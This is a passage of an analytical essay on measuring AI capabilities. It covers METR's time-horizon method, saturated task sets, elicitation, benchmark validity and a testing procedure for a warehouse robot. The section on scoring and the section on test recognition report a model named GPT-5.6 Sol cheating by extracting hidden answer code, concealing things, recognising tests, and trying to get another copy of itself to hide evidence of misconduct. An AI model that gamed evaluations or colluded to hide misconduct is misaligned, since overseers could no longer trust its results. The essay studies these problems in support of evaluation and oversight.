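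Whether this crosses the threshold depends partly on how much of the extra speed comes from AI. METR's best guess was about 80 per cent. Taken at face value, this means the models alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, just short of two years of progress in one. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on biological anchors and now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

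Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Some of the published evidence is weak. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these guesses very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and an individual's speedup is not the same as the whole company's.

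Even so, Anthropic's threshold is far more useful than an animal level would be, because people on both sides of the dispute can say what evidence would change their minds.

### How METR's time horizon works

METR is best known for a scale based on human working time, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long a person takes to do tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. It found that the horizon of the best models was around 110 minutes in early 2025 and had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

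The version that METR introduced in January 2026 uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires skilled professionals to do each task, typically about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid measured times for 29 per cent of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

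The model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and α and β are numbers estimated for each model. At the 50 per cent horizon both sides equal zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

If β is 0.69, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours would then have odds of 2 to 1 on a four-hour task and 4 to 1 on a two-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80 per cent, so its 80 per cent horizon would be only two hours. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore the more relevant figure for anyone who needs a reliable system.

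A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being about 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. A user who knows only the horizon can't tell which of these groups their task belongs to.

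The horizon also depends on which tasks are used. METR (2026) reported that when it enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same.

Human time is easier to understand than most benchmark scores, but it isn't an interval scale of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside this range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same problem arose with the puzzle box, where measuring in seconds and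 in boxes per minute gave the same order but different gaps.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find a model's limit, a tester needs tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR locates a model's ability between easy tasks it can do and hard ones it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few were left to show its upper limit. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and adds that METR has fewer long tasks than short ones and more often has to estimate how long the long ones take people.

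METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. A more precise estimate is difficult because METR's task set has few very long tasks. Suppose a set has only five tasks of that length and a model solves all five. A model with a true success rate of 55 per cent on such tasks would do that about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05), so the result can't clearly distinguish a model that succeeds slightly more than half the time from one that almost never fails. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

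To rule out a dangerous ability before release, a developer needs to see the model fail at something relevant. A test without enough hard items can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

By September 2026, another set of tasks had become nearly too easy to measure the ability it was testing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes how well the model solves problems without a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This ability matters because people who read a model's written reasoning may miss whatever it can work out without writing. Astra solved so many of the tasks that its time horizon could be estimated only as between eight minutes and an hour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics problems. The researchers who made the first estimate had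 earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

METR responded by adding harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended. Models did worse when a task needed judgement. In one such task, they had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

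These tasks are closer to real research, but a program can't mark them. People have to, and they may disagree about what counts as a good answer.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A test can also be hard to interpret because a model cheats. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR counts it as cheating when a model gets a better score by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking a rule, without solving the task as intended.

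The tester then has to decide how to score these attempts. Suppose a model solves four tasks out of ten honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its score is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the tester throws out the three tasks, it is four out of seven, or 57 per cent. METR's results for Sol differ much more:

| Cheating attempts | Invented example | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
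|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating left METR with no results for several of the most informative long tasks.

How to score cheating depends on why someone is testing the model. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes the test without working is useless to the company. But for someone worried about hacking, finding and exploiting a fault in a test is evidence of a relevant ability.

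METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion was probably sensible, but the best-known test of this ability contributed very little to it.

### Why a failed test may understate an ability

A model's score depends on how testers elicit its abilities as well as on the model itself. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points with a different harness, and the smaller model's performance in the text mazes varied with how many of its past turns it could see. A failure therefore shows only that the model didn't succeed with the interface, budget and effort the testers used. If the successes are genuine, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

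METR tries to raise this lower bound before the main test. It runs each model on a small practice set of tasks, chooses the software that gives the model its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It uses the larger test set only after this work is done, which avoids the error of keeping the best of several scores. METR also checks afterwards whether the limit on text was high enough for the model to finish.

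OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently one without the usual restrictions, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding software. A model that refuses a dangerous request will fail a test of whether it can carry it out. That result shows that the refusal worked, but it reveals little about what the model could do if someone got round the refusal.

Money can matter as much as the interface. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. An AI model was a cheaper way to get an improvement than people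 only at budgets below its horizon.

A tester who allowed $500 per run could judge the same models very differently from one who allowed $10,000. These figures are very rough, though, because the estimate for people relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses.

### Why a passed test may not show the named ability

Many benchmarks have only weak evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks for language models. Only about 16 per cent included statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models, and many did not clearly define what they aimed to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness.

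Zhou and colleagues distinguish two faults a benchmark can have. It lacks sensitivity if it has too few questions at some levels of the ability it is meant to measure. An arithmetic test with only easy sums, for example, can't distinguish a good mathematician from an excellent one. It lacks specificity if its questions also require other abilities, as when a pupil fails an arithmetic problem because it is written in difficult English. They found that many common benchmarks have at least one of these faults.

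METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks don't involve working with or against anyone else, rarely punish mistakes and seldom require careful use of a limited resource. METR acknowledges these differences. It has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs automatic checks, since code can pass every check and still be too messy to use.

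In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to the company's own records. This result isn't directly comparable with METR's measurement of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which seems far higher, because the models are different and so are the people whose hours are counted. METR's human testers are new to each task, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. If so, a task that takes an OpenAI employee three hours could take one of METR's testers 30 hours, and the difference between the two figures would disappear.

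Naam argues that this can't explain everything. He estimates that the task length at an 80 per cent success rate is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are unreliable, because his figure for OpenAI includes his own adjustment for unclear or unsolvable tasks and the benchmark figures are extrapolations. Still, a company that expected METR's horizon to hold in its own offices would probably be disappointed.

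### When a model recognises a test

Clever Hans performed differently when he couldn't see someone who knew the answer. A language model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment and said the model showed substantial situational awareness, meaning it could work out a good deal about its own circumstances.

This is a particular problem for tests of whether a model will behave well, because a model that recognises the test may behave well there but not in ordinary use. It can also affect tests of ability, since a model may not always perform as well as it can.

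Sol's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see. It cheated and concealed things, and OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR found the visibility of these faults reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI could detect them, it would probably also detect more serious ones, such as a systematic attempt to gain power.

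If a future model shows fewer faults, its developers might have made it better behaved, or training might have made it better at avoiding detection. METR concludes that testing a model before release can't show which happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out. OpenAI avoids training its models on whether their written reasoning looks acceptable, because that could teach them to leave out their real intentions.

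### A procedure for an unfamiliar system

A warehouse manager considering a robot controller that nobody has used before would learn much more from the following steps than from a claim that the controller is at rat or dog level.

1. State the use, including the system's access and surroundings. The controller will drive a wheeled arm that moves crates in one warehouse while people work nearby. It will have no connection to the internet.
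2. List the abilities that this use demands, and any that would make the system dangerous. The controller has to predict whether a stack will topple, notice people and recognise when it is unsure. Prunty and colleagues think that workers are better at saying what their own work requires than at predicting what an AI system can do, so the manager should ask the warehouse staff to help with this list.
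3. Choose tests with controls. The robot could face stacks it has never seen, including some that look unstable but are secretly bolted together. If it fails at ordinary stacks, the staff should check that it can make the same movements with a single crate on the floor.
4. Vary the interface. The testers should try different cameras, instructions and memory settings on practice stacks, then choose one set-up and count only new trials. They should also test the cheaper set-up if that is what the warehouse will actually buy.
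5. Report ranges and patterns of failure as well as averages.
6. Begin with a small supervised trial, and test again after any change to the model, the interface or the job.

Reporting a range matters even when a system makes no mistakes in testing. If the robot topples nothing in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be 1 per cent, because a robot with that rate would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in 20. At that rate, it would topple about 20 crates a day in a warehouse that moves 2,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

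The pattern of failures can matter more than their number. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system that fails predictably is often safer to use than a more capable one that fails unpredictably. If a robot drops 2 per cent of its crates and all the dropped crates are wet, staff can manage the problem fairly easily by keeping wet crates away from it. They can do little about a robot that drops 1 per cent for no apparent reason.

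Retesting after an update should cover old abilities as well as new ones, because an update can make a system worse at some things. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest leading model as of December 2026, to be more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. That is one user's impression, but a warehouse that tested only the new features of an updated controller could easily miss such a decline.

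A world model needs somewhat different tests because by itself it only predicts what will happen. Its risks depend on the planner that uses its predictions and on the machinery the planner controls. Testers should compare the model's predictions with what happens when someone pulls out the bottom crate. They should include cases where nobody can foresee the result and the model should predict a range of possible outcomes, as with LeCun's falling pen. They should repeat the tests with each new planner, which may choose actions unlike any the model has had to predict.

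A brain emulation would be a computer copy of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave like the original. The phrase "rat level" might be somewhat informative for an emulated rat, since its abilities should occur in the same combinations as a real rat's. Real rats could also serve as controls by taking the same tests. However, copying errors might damage one ability and leave the others intact, so the other tests would still be needed even if the emulation did well in a maze. Testers would also have to consider that the owner could run the emulation at a hundred times normal speed or make a thousand copies of it, and knowledge of rats wouldn't help them much with this.

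### Costs and objections

Careful testing is slow. A time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes METR at least one or two weeks. When METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart in May 2026, it still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Harder tasks also make the human comparison more expensive. METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour in its work on the expenditure horizon. At that rate, four attempts at a task cost $9,600 if it takes 16 hours and about $96,000 if it takes a month of full-time work. For a hundred month-long tasks, the human attempts alone would cost nearly $10 million.

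Developers would object to the delay, particularly if their competitors didn't have to wait. They would also object to retesting after every change, since they may adjust a model or its interface many times a month. A reasonable compromise would be to run a short set of tests after each change, and the full procedure only when the short tests show a difference or the system gets new tools or access. Regulators might reply that short tests can miss unexpected changes in ability.

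The two sides would also disagree about who should see the evidence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions. But it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. Naam calls Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's November report irresponsible. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is real, but it would be more convincing if an independent body had decided what to remove.

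OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. According to Zvi, it has also agreed to let at least some outside evaluators work inside the company. They could examine records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, which tests before release can't provide, but they would need permission to publish their findings.
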